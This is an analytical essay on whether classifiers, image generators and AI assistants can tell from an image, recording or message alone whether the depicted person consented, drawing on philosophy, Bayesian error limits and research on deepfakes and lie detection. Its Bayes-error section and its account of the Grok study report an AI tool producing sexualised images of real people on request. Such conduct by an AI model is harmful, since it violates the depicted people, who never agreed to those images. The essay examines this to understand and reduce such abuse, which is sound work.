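# Can an Automated System Tell from Content Alone Whether a Depicted Person Consented?

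## What consent is and what an automated system gets to see

For images and recordings, consent is a person's permission for a particular act by particular people, and the person who gives it can limit it or take it back. Automated systems now handle large numbers of photographs, videos, voice recordings and private messages. Social platforms run software that sorts what users post, other software makes or alters pictures on request, and conversational assistants process whatever people attach to their questions. Each system receives an artifact, meaning the image, video, recording or text itself, with no information about how it came about. The depicted person, whose body, face, voice or words appear in the artifact, takes no part in the exchange and cannot answer questions. Most of the evidence on judging consent from content alone concerns non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which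 means sexual or intimate images, real or synthetic, that somebody made or shared without the depicted person's consent. But the same problem arises with a holiday snapshot or a voice message.

### One photograph, four acts

Suppose a woman lets her boyfriend take an intimate photograph of her. He keeps it on his phone after they separate and later sends it to a friend. The friend uploads it to an image generator, an AI system that makes or alters pictures on request, to produce a new picture of her doing something she never did. She agreed to let him take the photograph, but not to him keeping or sharing it, or to his friend altering it.

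Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent*, points out that consenting to a sexual act does not mean consenting to a picture of it. Her example is a spy camera in a holiday rental, where the guests may have consented to everything except the recording. English law now makes the same distinction. According to the UK government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), Parliament has created an offence of taking or recording an intimate image without consent or a reasonable belief in it, and another of copying an intimate image that the sender shared only temporarily. The law firm Kingsley Napley gives a screenshot as the typical example of copying.

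In October 2015, Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered whether a man could keep intimate pictures that he and his former partner had made by agreement. She wanted them deleted, and she won. In *Zum Anspruch auf Löschung intimer Aufnahmen nach Beendigung einer Liebesbeziehung*, the law professor Gounalakis (2016) explains that the appeal court in Koblenz had reasoned that she could revoke her consent, whereas the federal judges found that she had implicitly limited it from the start to the length of the relationship, so there was nothing to revoke. On that reasoning, permission can expire without anyone saying so. Inforrm (2014), a media law blog that followed the case in the lower courts, reports that the man could still keep photographs of her in everyday clothes and on holiday, because these touched her personality rights less and were less likely to harm her reputation.

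The US Senate Commerce Committee said in its summary of the TAKE IT DOWN bill, which targets NCII, that a victim's consent to the creation of an authentic image is not consent to its publication.

Altering an image differs from the other acts because nothing further happens to the woman's body, but it is now an offence in Britain. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) reports that the government brought into force a ban on creating or requesting a "purported intimate image" of someone without their consent, after a controversy over edited sexualised pictures from Grok, the AI tool on the social network X. Benn argues that the depicted person should have a say because the altered picture still identifies her, and because people object to such pictures of themselves as a violation of their consent. She also considers defamation and invasion of privacy, but finds that neither fully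 explains the wrong.

### The parts of a permission

A complete description of a permission states who gave it, to whom, for which act, for how long, and whether the giver has since withdrawn it. If two people appear in a photograph, neither can agree on behalf of the other. The recipient matters just as much. *Did They Consent to That?* (Qin, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 52 adults in Europe who share intimate images, 24 of them sex workers. They sent pictures to spouses, friends, dates, strangers online and customers, and often to several of these groups. Some set rules for recipients. When a file reaches a third party, those rules are usually no longer attached to it.

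Consent can have finer limits than a list of names. Under German law, Gounalakis notes, a person may limit consent to a particular place, purpose, medium or period. In *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, Woodard distinguishes what consent is from the range of actions it covers, which people often conflate in everyday talk. She imagines letting a friend stay in her summer house. She has clearly consented to the stay, but the two might still disagree about whether the friend may bring a partner or a dog. Disputes over photographs are often about scope in the same way, since the person did consent to something.

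Permission can also look complete but be invalid. The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* defines consent as "an affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization" by someone free from force, fraud, duress, misrepresentation, or coercion. European Union data protection law has its own definition. Coercion, here and below, means pressure or a threat that makes apparent agreement invalid.

### State of mind or communicated act

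Philosophers disagree about what a permission consists of, and the disagreement bears directly on where anyone should look for one.

Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, holds that consent depends on a particular state of mind, in which the consenting person intends the other's act. That state of mind is enough for what she calls prima facie consent, without any observable conduct, although youth, insanity or duress can still deprive the consent of moral force. Alexander (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent (II)*, agrees that consent is mental but doubts that anybody can intend what another person does. He observes that people are often relieved when someone does not use the permission they gave. On his account, the consenting person intends to forgo any moral objection. A woman who tells her partner he may keep a photograph, while hoping he will delete it, has consented in Alexander's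 sense but arguably not in Hurd's.

Both versions rest on an argument from autonomy. If consent matters because it gives people control over their own boundaries, they should be able to permit something simply by deciding to, and requiring them to announce the decision adds a burden. According to *Defective Normative Powers* (2022), the role of words on this view is to inform the other person that a permission already exists.

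Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, argues instead that valid consent always requires public behaviour, and that where the stakes are high this behaviour has to be communication. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, had answered an earlier version of his argument. They agreed that a promise must be heard to count as a promise, but argued that a person can permit something without saying so.

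In one of Dougherty's test cases, two shy and inexperienced people both want to have sex and go ahead without either saying or signaling it. Dougherty accepts that on his view this encounter is non-consensual, because the mere absence of protest is too ambiguous to count as consent. His critics object that he must then equate the young man with someone who knowingly proceeds with an unwilling partner. Dougherty replies that whether an act is permissible and how bad it is are separate matters. He holds that acting without expressed agreement is wrong but acting against a person's will is much worse, and that the law could punish the two differently or leave the lesser wrong unpunished. This reply works, and it also applies to pictures. Posting a photograph of a friend without asking, when she would have been delighted, is a lesser wrong than posting one she begged to keep private.

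Dougherty concedes that intuitions about such cases conflict and that appealing to them has not settled the dispute. Bolinger, in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, starts instead from the purpose of consent. She imagines a world in which surgery is permissible only if the patient truly and stably desires it. A patient asks for an operation that would probably improve his life. The surgeon may reasonably refuse, because she cannot be sure that he is sincere or knows his own mind, and operating would seriously wrong him if he is mistaken. Consent solves her problem by shifting the risk to the patient, but only if she can observe it. Bolinger concludes that communicating consent should ordinarily be enough for consent. She also objects to the many communicative theories that require a sincere intention behind the words, because they leave recipients and third parties unable to check whether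 permission exists, much like the mental theories do.

If Hurd and Alexander are right, a photograph cannot show consent. An observer may guess at a decision from the mood on a person's face, but a decision about who may see the picture next month has no particular look. If Dougherty is right, detection is somewhat more feasible, because consent is then partly an event that a camera or microphone could record. For example, a person might say on video that her partner may post the clip. Bolinger's account makes detection easiest, since such words would ordinarily create the permission as well as report it. But most photographs contain no words, and people commonly give permission to share or alter a picture, if they give it at all, after it has been taken. Even a video of someone giving permission could not show whether she changed her mind the following week.

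Dougherty's later work, *The Scope of Consent* (2021), ties consent still more closely to evidence. It treats consent as behaviour that expresses the giver's will, and what the consent covers depends on the evidence about how to interpret that behaviour. On Woodard's account of the theory, this evidence includes conventions, earlier exchanges, knowledge of the person, and whatever the recipient had a duty to find out, often by just asking. Woodard complains that this is extremely demanding even for the people involved. An automated system is worse placed because it does not know the person, sees earlier exchanges only if somebody supplies them, and cannot ask her. Most of the evidence the theory relies on is therefore outside the image.

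### Four ways consent can be missing

The depicted person may not have known she was being recorded, as with a hidden camera. She may have known but complied under coercion, as when an extortionist demands pictures. She may have agreed to the image being made but not to it being shared. Or the image may be synthetic, and she never took part in anything. Qin and colleagues classify all of these as image-based sexual abuse, a term that also covers threats to share images and the sending of unwanted pictures.

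Consent can be missing at different stages. A hidden camera records someone without their consent, and the image might show some trace of that. Coercion may happen before the recording, for example in a message sent an hour earlier. When someone willingly poses for a picture that is later shared without their consent, the violation happens after the image is made. A synthetic image has no original scene to consent to, so the questions about consent concern the use of the person's likeness.

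Real cases combine them. The friend in the opening example made a synthetic image from a photograph that the woman had willingly posed for but never agreed to circulate. The first pornographic deepfakes to reach wide attention, which Benn traces to a Reddit user in 2017, put actresses' faces on the bodies of porn performers. Such a video depicts two people, but only the performer took part in a shoot, so a finding about the performer's consent would not establish whether the actress consented.

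How often each occurs is hard to say. Qin and colleagues interviewed 52 people, of whom 42 percent had experienced image-based sexual abuse. Most of those affected had willingly made images that were then shared without their consent, and only one participant reported an image created without consent. These proportions cannot be generalised to the public, because the researchers recruited through social media, community organisations and personal contacts, and interviewed only people who had shared intimate content in the past year. The proportions also overrepresent abuse that victims can discover, since a person filmed in secret may never learn of it. For wider populations, *The Sociotechnical Stack* (Qiwei, McDonald and colleagues, 2024) cites studies suggesting that one in six adults has had intimate content shared without consent. Qin and colleagues cite an estimate of one in three for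 image-based sexual abuse as a whole.

### What the three kinds of system receive

A moderation classifier is a model that sorts posted material for removal, restriction or human review. It receives the post, any caption, and data about the account, such as its age or earlier complaints against it. Because it evaluates the photograph when it is posted, the permission that matters is permission for this account holder to publish it on this platform. The classifier normally does not receive the private conversation in which the picture was first sent. In the example, a classifier on the platform where the friend posts would receive an image, perhaps a line of text, and the record of an account belonging to someone the woman has never met.

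An image generator receives a request and often a source image. The request states the act that would need consent, which a classifier usually has to infer. But the source image was made before the request, so unless it shows a signed release, it cannot show whether the depicted person agreed to that act. Sometimes the user supplies only a name and no image.

An AI assistant, a general conversational model that reads, describes, writes or acts for a user, can receive far more, including a long conversation, photographs, a voice memo or a pasted thread of private messages. This is the only setting where the input might plausibly include a communicated permission, such as a screenshot of a message in which the woman tells her boyfriend he may post the picture. But the user chose that screenshot, and he could have left out the next message or written the whole exchange himself. The assistant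 can ask him for more detail, but his reply will still be his account of what she wanted.

The first question is whether a system can determine from an artifact that the depicted person validly permitted this particular person to do this particular act, and has not since withdrawn that permission. The second is whether the answer changes when the system also has the caption, request or conversation that came with the artifact. Recognising that a picture is sexual, or that software generated it, does not answer either question. Nor does guessing that the person would have agreed if asked, which philosophers call hypothetical consent. A system that cannot determine whether the person consented might still find evidence that makes consent more or less likely, but the value of that evidence depends on how reliably it is associated with missing consent.

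## Why the same image can exist with or without consent

Suppose the woman from the earlier example posts one of the couple's intimate photographs on her own account because she wants people to see it. A year later, her former partner posts his copy of the same file without asking her. The two uploads are identical in every pixel, so a program that examines only the pixels has to give both the same result. It will either allow the upload she didn't consent to or remove the one she chose to post.

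Any classifier with fixed settings, however large, gives the same output for the same input. It will therefore return the same verdict on identical photographs whether or not the person depicted consented. Further training can change that verdict, but it will still be the same in both cases.

### A fact about the file's history

*What Colour are your bits?*, a 2004 essay by the computer scientist who blogs as mskala, made an early version of this argument. It uses "Colour" for facts about where data came from, which matter to lawyers but can't be determined from the data alone. In one example, a friend recorded John Cage's silent composition *4'33"* by performing another piece with the volume at zero. The file was identical to one filled with zeros, yet the friend insisted that only his was a recording of Cage. That was a joke, but the essay then discusses photographs of people having sex,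 and observes that no one can tell from such a picture whether they consented to the sex, let alone to the photograph. This is true of both paper prints and digital files.

The essay also discusses computer viruses. Unlike consent, infection depends only on a file's contents, so every exact copy of a file has the same status, even though antivirus software may fail to recognise an infection. The person shown in an image may have consented to one copy but not to another that is identical.

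Philosophers would call consent an extrinsic property of the file. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) quotes a test from David Lewis, on which perfect duplicates share all their intrinsic properties but can differ in their extrinsic ones if their surroundings differ. By this test, the number of pixels in a photograph is intrinsic, while the depicted person's permission to post it is extrinsic. The entry also gives the example of Xanthippe, who became a widow when Socrates died, although nothing in her changed. Similarly, if the depicted person withdraws permission, the photograph stays the same, but a verdict that the person consents is no longer correct.

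Real uploads may rarely be identical, but the differences between them only record how somebody handled each file. The former partner may post a screenshot or a cropped version with different traces of compression, but the woman might crop or screenshot her own picture too. These differences would help a classifier only to the extent that people who post without consent handle files differently from people who post with it, so the classifier could only estimate the probability of consent.

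### Bayes' rule and the lowest possible error

Let x be the artifact, N the case in which consent is missing, and C the case in which the depicted person consented. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can take this form:

P(N | x) / P(C | x) = (P(N) / P(C)) × (P(x | N) / P(x | C))

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds that consent is missing once the system has examined the artifact. The first term on the right is the prior odds, which come from the base rate, the share of cases in a given stream of material where consent is missing. The last term is the likelihood ratio, the probability of this artifact appearing when consent is missing divided by the probability of it appearing when consent is present. If the artifact is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds, so examining the artifact gives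 the system no information about consent.

In a hypothetical stream of 1,000 uploads, 30 lack consent and every picture has a likelihood ratio of 1. The odds that a picture lacks consent are therefore 30 to 970 both before and after the system examines it. The system makes 30 mistakes if it passes everything, an error rate of 3 percent, and 970 if it removes everything. If it removes a fraction q of the uploads at random, its expected error rate is 0.03 × (1 − q) + 0.97 × q, which is lowest when q is zero. The lowest expected error rate any model can achieve is therefore 3 percent, the smaller of the two shares.

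Statisticians call this minimum the Bayes error. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) gives the general formula as the average of min{η(x), 1 − η(x)} over all inputs x, where η(x) is the probability of one of the two classes given x. The minimum depends only on the data, so the choice of model doesn't affect it.

The system with a 3 percent error rate catches none of the 30 violations. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, warn that when one class is rare, a classifier can get a near-zero error rate by always guessing the common one. For such data, they recommend the balanced error rate and AUC instead. The balanced error rate averages the error rates within the two classes, which here are the rate of false permission (treating non-consensual material as consensual) and the rate of false refusal (blocking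 consensual material). AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen non-consensual case a higher score than a randomly chosen consensual one. If the artifact leaves the odds unchanged, the formulas that Ushio and colleagues prove give a best possible value of one half for both measures, the same as a coin toss. Anyone who advertises a consent detector with 97 percent accuracy should therefore also publish the base rate of non-consensual cases in the test material.

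Base rates vary a great deal, even for a single product. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, examined about 50,000 public conversations on X from February and March 2026 in which Grok had generated an image, and judged that about 3 percent contained a fulfilled request for sexualised imagery of a real person. Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite much higher estimates for one week around the turn of the year, when users asked Grok for about 4.4 million images and more than 3 million of the results were sexualised. The two counts use different definitions, and neither establishes whether the person in any given image consented. Still, a system with only the base rate to rely on would have needed very different assumptions in January and in March.

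The likelihood ratio can differ from 1 even when the same file can appear in both situations. Suppose pictures of a certain kind are three times as common among non-consensual uploads as among consensual ones. If the prior odds that consent is missing are 3 to 97, the posterior odds are 9 to 97, a probability of about 8.5 percent. That might justify sending such pictures to a human reviewer, depending on the operator's threshold. But the system would assign the same probability whether the woman or her former partner uploaded the picture.

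The argument does not depend on the content being sexual or being an image. For example, an actor may license a recording of her voice for cloning, and a stranger may copy the same recording from her website. Adding a caption or a request to the input changes x and may change the ratio, but the argument still applies whenever the depicted person and someone acting against her wishes could both submit the same file and words.

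### Why missing consent shows more readily

Some content is strong evidence that consent was missing, such as a video of someone who is unconscious, footage from a camera hidden in a bathroom, or visible signs of coercion. It is much harder to think of a picture that would be equally strong evidence of consent. *Understanding the Complexities of Responsibly Sharing NSFW Content Online (2025)*, a study of Reddit, lists textual clues such as a poster's remark that the woman does not know about the post. All the clues it lists point to missing consent, though the researchers were looking for abuse rather than permission.

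Part of the reason is that consent requires every part of a permission to be in order, from who gave it to whether it still stands. A single frame can reveal that one part failed, which is enough to show that consent is missing. To establish consent, the material would have to settle every part, including some that concern events after the recording.

Many non-consensual uploads are pictures that the depicted person made willingly and somebody else later leaked. Let s be the share of non-consensual uploads that arose this way, and assume for now that leaked pictures look like the ones people choose to post of themselves. Then any picture that occurs among consensual uploads also occurs among non-consensual ones, at no less than s times the rate. In symbols, the likelihood ratio P(x | N) / P(x | C) is at least s.

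If s is 0.8, the most reassuring picture possible lowers the odds of missing consent from 3:97 to 2.4:97, which reduces the probability from 3 percent to about 2.4 percent. There is no similar limit on how much a picture can raise the probability. A scene fifty times as common without consent as with it raises the probability from 3 percent to about 61 percent. The value of 0.8 is only an illustration, and the interviews by Qin and colleagues cannot supply a real figure for any platform.

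The assumption about leaked pictures can also be challenged. A professionally lit studio photograph probably did not come from a former partner's phone, so it might lower the odds of a violation further than calculated. But people also sell professional-looking intimate pictures, and a customer who reposts one without permission commits a violation. How much a polished appearance should lower the odds depends on how common such reposting is on the platform.

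Signs that consent is missing can also mislead, because performers stage hidden-camera scenes and people pretend to be asleep. Signs of willingness are even weaker evidence in a synthetic image than in other images, because a generator can show anyone smiling. The expression then reflects only the user's request or the model's tendencies.

### Why detecting AI generation does not help

Computer scientists have put much more work into a neighbouring problem, which is how to tell whether software made or altered an image. It is tempting to treat a solution to that problem as at least a partial solution to this one. *Position*, which its authors presented at the machine learning conference ICML, argues against doing so. It sets out the possibilities in a two-by-two table, in which "safe" and "harmful" depend on consent:

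| | Safe | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Artistic nudity that people make with AI to express themselves | AI-generated NCII |
| Authentic | Consensual pornography | Traditional NCII |

A perfect detector of AI generation would show whether an image is synthetic (the row) but not whether the depicted person consented (the column). A platform that removed everything synthetic would delete the self-portrait in the top left and keep the leaked photograph in the bottom right. Both uploads in the opening example are authentic, so the detector would give the same correct answer for each, which would not help determine consent.

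Qiwei and colleagues trace the confusion to a difference in who is harmed. A faked political speech harms viewers by deceiving them, and labelling it as fake can undo much of that harm. NCII harms the person it depicts, whether or not anyone believes the picture is real. Forums that host sexual deepfakes often already label them as fake. Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, quote a deepfake creator who thought women could avoid harm by saying the picture was not of them. They also cite a survey in which labelling pornographic deepfakes as fictional did not make people think they were less wrong.

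Labels can make matters worse. If a platform asks only that users disclose AI generation, an abuser who complies may keep the picture online. A victim of traditional NCII may also be protecting herself by suggesting that a leaked photograph is fake, and a public "authentic" label would take that protection away.

To find out how much attention researchers pay to the problem, Qiwei and colleagues searched for papers on deepfake detection, forensics and watermarking from 2020 to 2025. They kept papers that came from leading conferences or had more than 80 citations, then took the 100 most cited. After excluding papers on unrelated tasks, such as finding tumours in scans, they had 39. Of these, 34 did not mention NCII, five mentioned it only in passing, and none designed a method for it.

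The search terms included detection and watermarking, which helps explain why most of the results were tools for establishing authenticity. Ranking by citations also favours older and more general work, so a specialised method from 2025 could easily have missed the cut. The survey therefore does not prove that nobody has built anything for NCII. It does show that the most influential defences had a different purpose, which is a good reason not to reuse their scores as evidence about consent.

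Detecting AI generation can still help when a system combines it with other findings. Qiwei and colleagues recommend using it as an internal flag, so that a platform restricts or reviews sexualised synthetic images of real people without publicly labelling them. This recommendation relies on a policy for handling such images when consent is unknown, because the detector does not show whether the person consented.

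### Child sexual abuse material and lists of known files

Automated detection has worked better for child sexual abuse material, but platforms cannot simply extend it to adults, mainly because the law removes the question of consent only for children. A child cannot validly agree to such an image, so Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, describe this material as never consensual. The system has to establish what the image depicts and whether the person is under eighteen. Age can be hard to judge, but it is a fact about the person in the picture and is often visible.

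A finding that one copy of an image is child abuse material therefore applies to every other copy, because no permission from the child could make any of them acceptable. Once investigators have confirmed a file, software can compute its perceptual hash, a fingerprint that also matches slightly altered versions, and search for it elsewhere. Ding and Suresh point out that tools such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA can therefore use existing databases of known illegal images. They criticise a 2024 report by the US standards agency NIST for treating child and adult material as though the same methods suited both.

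Platforms also use perceptual hashes to find adult NCII, but the information about consent comes from whoever put the file on the list, usually because the depicted person reported it. A match shows only that a new upload resembles the reported one. If the woman in the example reports her former partner's post and later publishes the photograph again herself, the hash will match her upload too.

NudeNet is a widely used dataset of more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites, and researchers use it to train nudity detectors. According to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, image matching and manual review found nearly 680 images that the centre knew or suspected to be abuse material or other harmful material involving minors. The centre did not look for abuse images it did not already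 know of, so the true number may be higher. No comparable audit is possible for the adults in the dataset, because a list of reported files might identify some who had objected, but an image's absence from the list would not show that anyone had agreed.

### No reliable labels for adults

Developers normally train a classifier on examples with known answers, called ground truth. A consent classifier would need many images with reliable labels showing whether the depicted person consented. The datasets that computer scientists use for related work do not have such labels.

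In *Stop the Nonconsensual Use of Nude Images in Research*, Cintaqia, Arya and colleagues reviewed 153 computer science papers that used real nude images and found none that discussed whether the people in them had consented. Almost two thirds of the papers created new datasets, and a fifth of those did not mention a source. Others took images from Reddit, Google or 4chan, where people often distribute nonconsensual intimate images. In one case the researchers used images reportedly extracted from "hidden or self cameras". This description groups covert recordings with selfies, which a consent classifier would have to tell apart.

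A detector trained on such data can become very good at recognising nudity but cannot learn to recognise consent, because nobody recorded which images were consensual. Cintaqia and colleagues add that even when subjects had consented to the original publication, they had not consented to researchers collecting and using their images. More than half of the papers also reproduced nude images as examples, sometimes with uncensored faces.

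One proposed remedy is a data trust, a collection of nude and sexual images that people knowingly contribute for research, with ongoing informed consent and a say in how it is run. This would solve the ethical problem for nudity detection. For consent detection, it would supply only the consensual examples. Researchers would still need non-consensual ones, and gathering those repeats the violation unless the victims agree to it. The two sets would also come from different sources, so a model trained to separate donated photographs from leaked ones might score well by recognising differences in cameras or image quality, then fail on a leaked photograph from the same phone as a donated one.

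Even careful researchers with more context than a classifier normally has could not label individual cases for consent afterwards. In the Grok study, one person reviewed all 2,643 conversations that a model had flagged, reading the text and examining the images where they were available, and confirmed 1,526 as fulfilled requests for intimate imagery. The user claimed to be the person in the picture in 57 of these cases and wrote about someone else in the other 1,469. Fontana and colleagues concluded that the great majority were probably non-consensual, which is reasonable for the group as a whole. But they could not verify any user's identity, and they state that they cannot determine consent in individual cases.

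### Whether a synthetic image shows a real person

A synthetic image may not depict a real person, and this uncertainty comes before any question of consent. NCII involving an adult requires somebody real and identifiable. Mai and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, describe an investigator who finds an AI-generated intimate image on a suspect's device, in a jurisdiction where possessing NCII is illegal. The image may be NCII if its subject is real, but not if she is fictional. They list determining which is the case as an open technical problem.

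The difficulty depends on how someone made the image. Face swapping and inpainting, which replaces part of a picture such as the clothing, both start from a photograph of a real person, so the result may contain that person's likeness. A fully generated face may match nobody, or it may partly reproduce someone from the training data. Existing legal guidance does not specify how close the resemblance has to be.

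The obvious technical way to match two faces is to measure their similarity and set a cut-off. Mai and colleagues discuss a study of six systems for synthetic faces, in which this method linked generated faces to real people in the training data. But when human reviewers checked the matches, some contained no visible face, and the reviewers disagreed about whether the faces in others were alike. Tattoos, skin marks and vein patterns help identify people in ordinary forensic work, but it is unclear whether anyone has tested them on synthetic images.

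People find the task difficult too. Three of the researchers in the Grok study independently labelled a sample of 200 conversations. Their overall agreement was substantial, at about 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of their disagreements came from uncertainty about whether the picture showed a real person, or whether the original and edited images showed the same person. In a separate exercise, two annotators classified the public role of the people depicted, and their agreement was only 0.44. They often disagreed about whether someone was a private individual or an adult content creator, a distinction that might have helped in estimating how likely consent was.

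The probability that a synthetic image is NCII is the chance that it shows a real person multiplied by the chance that such a person did not consent. If a platform estimates these at 60 percent and 90 percent, the result is 54 percent. An image generator that edits an uploaded photograph can often put the first figure much higher, because it receives the source picture with the request. A platform that later receives only the finished image has to estimate both.

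## Recognising coercion or unawareness in what the depicted person does and says

A recording may show someone objecting to the camera, lying unconscious or never looking at the lens. A system has good reason to look for such behaviour because it can raise the likelihood ratio well above 1. The size of the ratio depends on how often the same behaviour appears in recordings the person agreed to, and nobody seems to have measured that for most signs.

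### Refusal, restraint and unconsciousness

A spoken refusal is the most informative sign. If a woman says "stop filming" and the recording continues, that is strong evidence that she did not consent to it, on any of the theories of consent described earlier. The words still need interpreting. "Stop" on its own may refer to something the other person is doing rather than to the camera. Relatives say "don't film me" while laughing at a birthday party, actors say it because it is in the script, and couples who role-play sometimes agree beforehand that "no" will not count as a refusal and another word will. Someone who refuses at the time may also consent later, as when a relative who objected at the party likes the clip the next day and posts it herself.

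Gestures are harder to interpret than words. A person holding a hand in front of her face may be objecting to the picture or shielding her eyes from the sun.

Written refusals can be very clear. Someone who pastes a thread of private messages into an AI assistant may include one in which the sender wrote "please don't show this to anyone". Here the depicted person has limited sharing in their own words, which almost never happens in a photograph. But the same sentence could appear in a message about a surprise party, where the limit would lapse once the party was over.

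Restraint shows that a person cannot move freely, but not whether they agreed to it. A picture of someone with tied wrists could come from an assault, a scene between consenting adults, a film set or an escapologist's act. A longer recording may include the people agreeing on what will happen, but whoever posts it decides where the clip starts and ends. How strongly restraint suggests coercion also depends on the material being screened. Restraint is so common in consensual posts on a site for bondage enthusiasts that it hardly changes the odds of coercion there, but it would be a good reason to look more closely at a clip found among ordinary holiday videos.

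Unconsciousness is the closest to decisive evidence that a person did not consent, because an unconscious person cannot agree to anything at that moment. But a system must first establish that the person is unconscious, and closed eyes and a slack posture look much the same in sleep, rest and performance. The person may also have agreed beforehand, as a patient might when a hospital films an operation for teaching. Permission to share can also come later. For example, a traveller might see a photo a friend took of him asleep on a train and tell the friend to post it, although he never agreed to being photographed.

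### Camera position and gaze

Footage from a high, fixed angle in which nobody acknowledges the camera suggests that the people in it did not know it was there, but security cameras and baby monitors produce similar footage, often with the knowledge of everyone in the room. A phone on a shelf records from the same angle whether a couple put it there to film themselves or a man hid it there. The footage is more suspicious if one person adjusts the camera and the other never seems to notice it, though performers can stage that too.

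Looking away from the lens is much weaker evidence. Sports photographers and wedding guests often photograph people who are looking elsewhere, and models look away because the photographer asks them to. Eye contact does not establish consent either. A person can look straight at a phone without realising that it is recording, or look into a camera because the person filming has ordered them to.

Software may also mistake the way someone's head is turned for where they are looking. *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (2025) found this error in models that answer questions about pictures. Such a model could conclude that a woman is looking at the lens when she is facing it but watching the person beside it.

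Computer scientists have nonetheless used gaze and position to separate the subjects of a photograph from bystanders, usually so that software can blur the bystanders. In 2020, Hasan and colleagues trained an early classifier to do this, using online raters' judgements of who in a photograph was a subject. *Securing Bystander Privacy in Mixed Reality While Protecting the User Experience* (2023) describes later systems. Some measure how close a person is to the centre of the frame or whether she is looking at the camera. Another, BystandAR, uses the gaze and voice of the person operating the device. These systems fail in unusual contexts. For example, a passer-by who is near the centre and looking at the camera may lose protection. A malicious user can also override BystandAR's protection.

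The raters' label describes a person's role in the picture, which is a poor proxy for consent in intimate images. The victim of a hidden camera is usually the subject of the picture, so a classifier of this kind would classify her as not needing protection.

*BLINDSPOT* (2025) addresses consent more directly, defining a bystander as anyone in view, other than the device's user, who has not explicitly agreed to being captured. The device blurs or unblurs a bystander's face according to a preference she signals, in some versions with an LED emitter or a radio tag, rather than one inferred from her behaviour. The designers also consider cases where someone else signals in her place, either deliberately or by standing too close in a crowd.

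Image-privacy classifiers predict whether a picture is private, which is a different question from whether the person in it consented. Baia and Cavallaro, in *Image-guided topic modeling for interpretable privacy classification*, trained one using labels that reflect how people perceive a picture's content. One group of similar pictures in their data is labelled "boudoir". Most viewers might call such a photograph private even if the woman in it had commissioned it for her own website.

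### Willing behaviour under a threat outside the frame

Apparent willingness is weaker evidence of consent than apparent refusal is of non-consent, partly because a person under threat has a reason to look willing. An extortionist who demands a video can also demand that the victim smile and say she is making it freely, and the threat may be in a message outside the file. People who consent seldom have a reason to feign refusal, except in a performance.

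Victims may also act willing without being told to. According to *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication*, faces that observers call happy can serve to appease someone, and faces they call fearful can signal submission. *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* cites an experiment in which people smiled during both a frustrating task and a delightful one. Neither finding comes from people under threat, but together they make it plausible that a frightened person would smile at the man who frightens her.

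Written words can mislead in the same way. Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *Same violence, different answer*, built a test around a woman whose boyfriend wants to see her phone's location. She refuses, he gets upset, and she asks an AI assistant to write him an apology that accepts all the blame and promises to comply. In one reply, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash warned her that an argument like his was a form of manipulation, then drafted a letter with the line "I have decided to turn on location sharing". A system given only the letter would have a clear statement of willingness without the history that makes it doubtful.

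### How well people detect deception

The closest large body of evidence on whether a careful observer could see through such a performance comes from experiments on lying. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether others were telling the truth. In a typical study, about 41 judges each assessed 16 messages from 16 strangers. The messages typically lasted 52 seconds, and in most studies half of them were lies. The judges had no equipment or training for the task.

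People judging whether statements were truths or lies were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They recognised 61 percent of truths but only 47 percent of lies, so they erred mainly by believing lies. Since they also judged 39 percent of truths to be lies, a verdict of "lying" had a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 (47/39). If hidden coercion were as easy to detect as these lies, a verdict of "coerced" would raise a 3 percent probability that consent was missing to about 3.6 percent.

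Sound helped judges tell lies from truths more than pictures did. Judges were right 50.5 percent of the time with silent video, 53 percent with sound alone and 54 percent with both. Even transcripts led to better judgements than silent video. Judges who saw only the speaker's face were practically unable to tell lies from truths. A still photograph shows less behaviour than a silent video of the same moment, so there is little reason to expect better results from photographs.

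Bond and DePaulo argue that people do have some ability to detect lies. The effect ranks at about the 60th percentile in size among those that social psychologists have studied in meta-analyses. That is a fair point about human psychology, but it doesn't make a verdict on a single video any more reliable.

The studies also found that speakers who badly wanted to be believed looked less honest. In silent video, judges classified 47 percent of these speakers as truthful, compared with 54 percent of the others. Bond and DePaulo suggest that anxious people resemble the popular image of a liar, whether or not they are lying. Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) gives false stereotypes as one of two proposed explanations for poor lie detection. An observer looking for coercion could similarly misread a woman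 who is nervous because she has never posed before.

In experiments, some familiarity with the speaker improved accuracy from 52.3 to 55.9 percent. A platform that holds years of someone's videos might therefore do slightly better than one with only the disputed clip.

None of these experiments measured the detection of coercion. The participants lied because researchers asked them to, and in more than half of the samples they had no particular incentive to succeed, whereas someone under threat may be terrified. Higher stakes might make pretence easier to detect. When experimenters varied motivation within a study, judges were somewhat better at telling lies from truths when the speakers were motivated, but comparisons between studies showed no such difference. Some victims may want an observer to notice and leave deliberate hints, which a participant trying to deceive has no reason to do.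 The research also doesn't apply to open force or a spoken refusal, where the victim is not pretending. It does give good reason to doubt anyone who feels sure, after watching a stranger for a minute, that her willingness is sincere.

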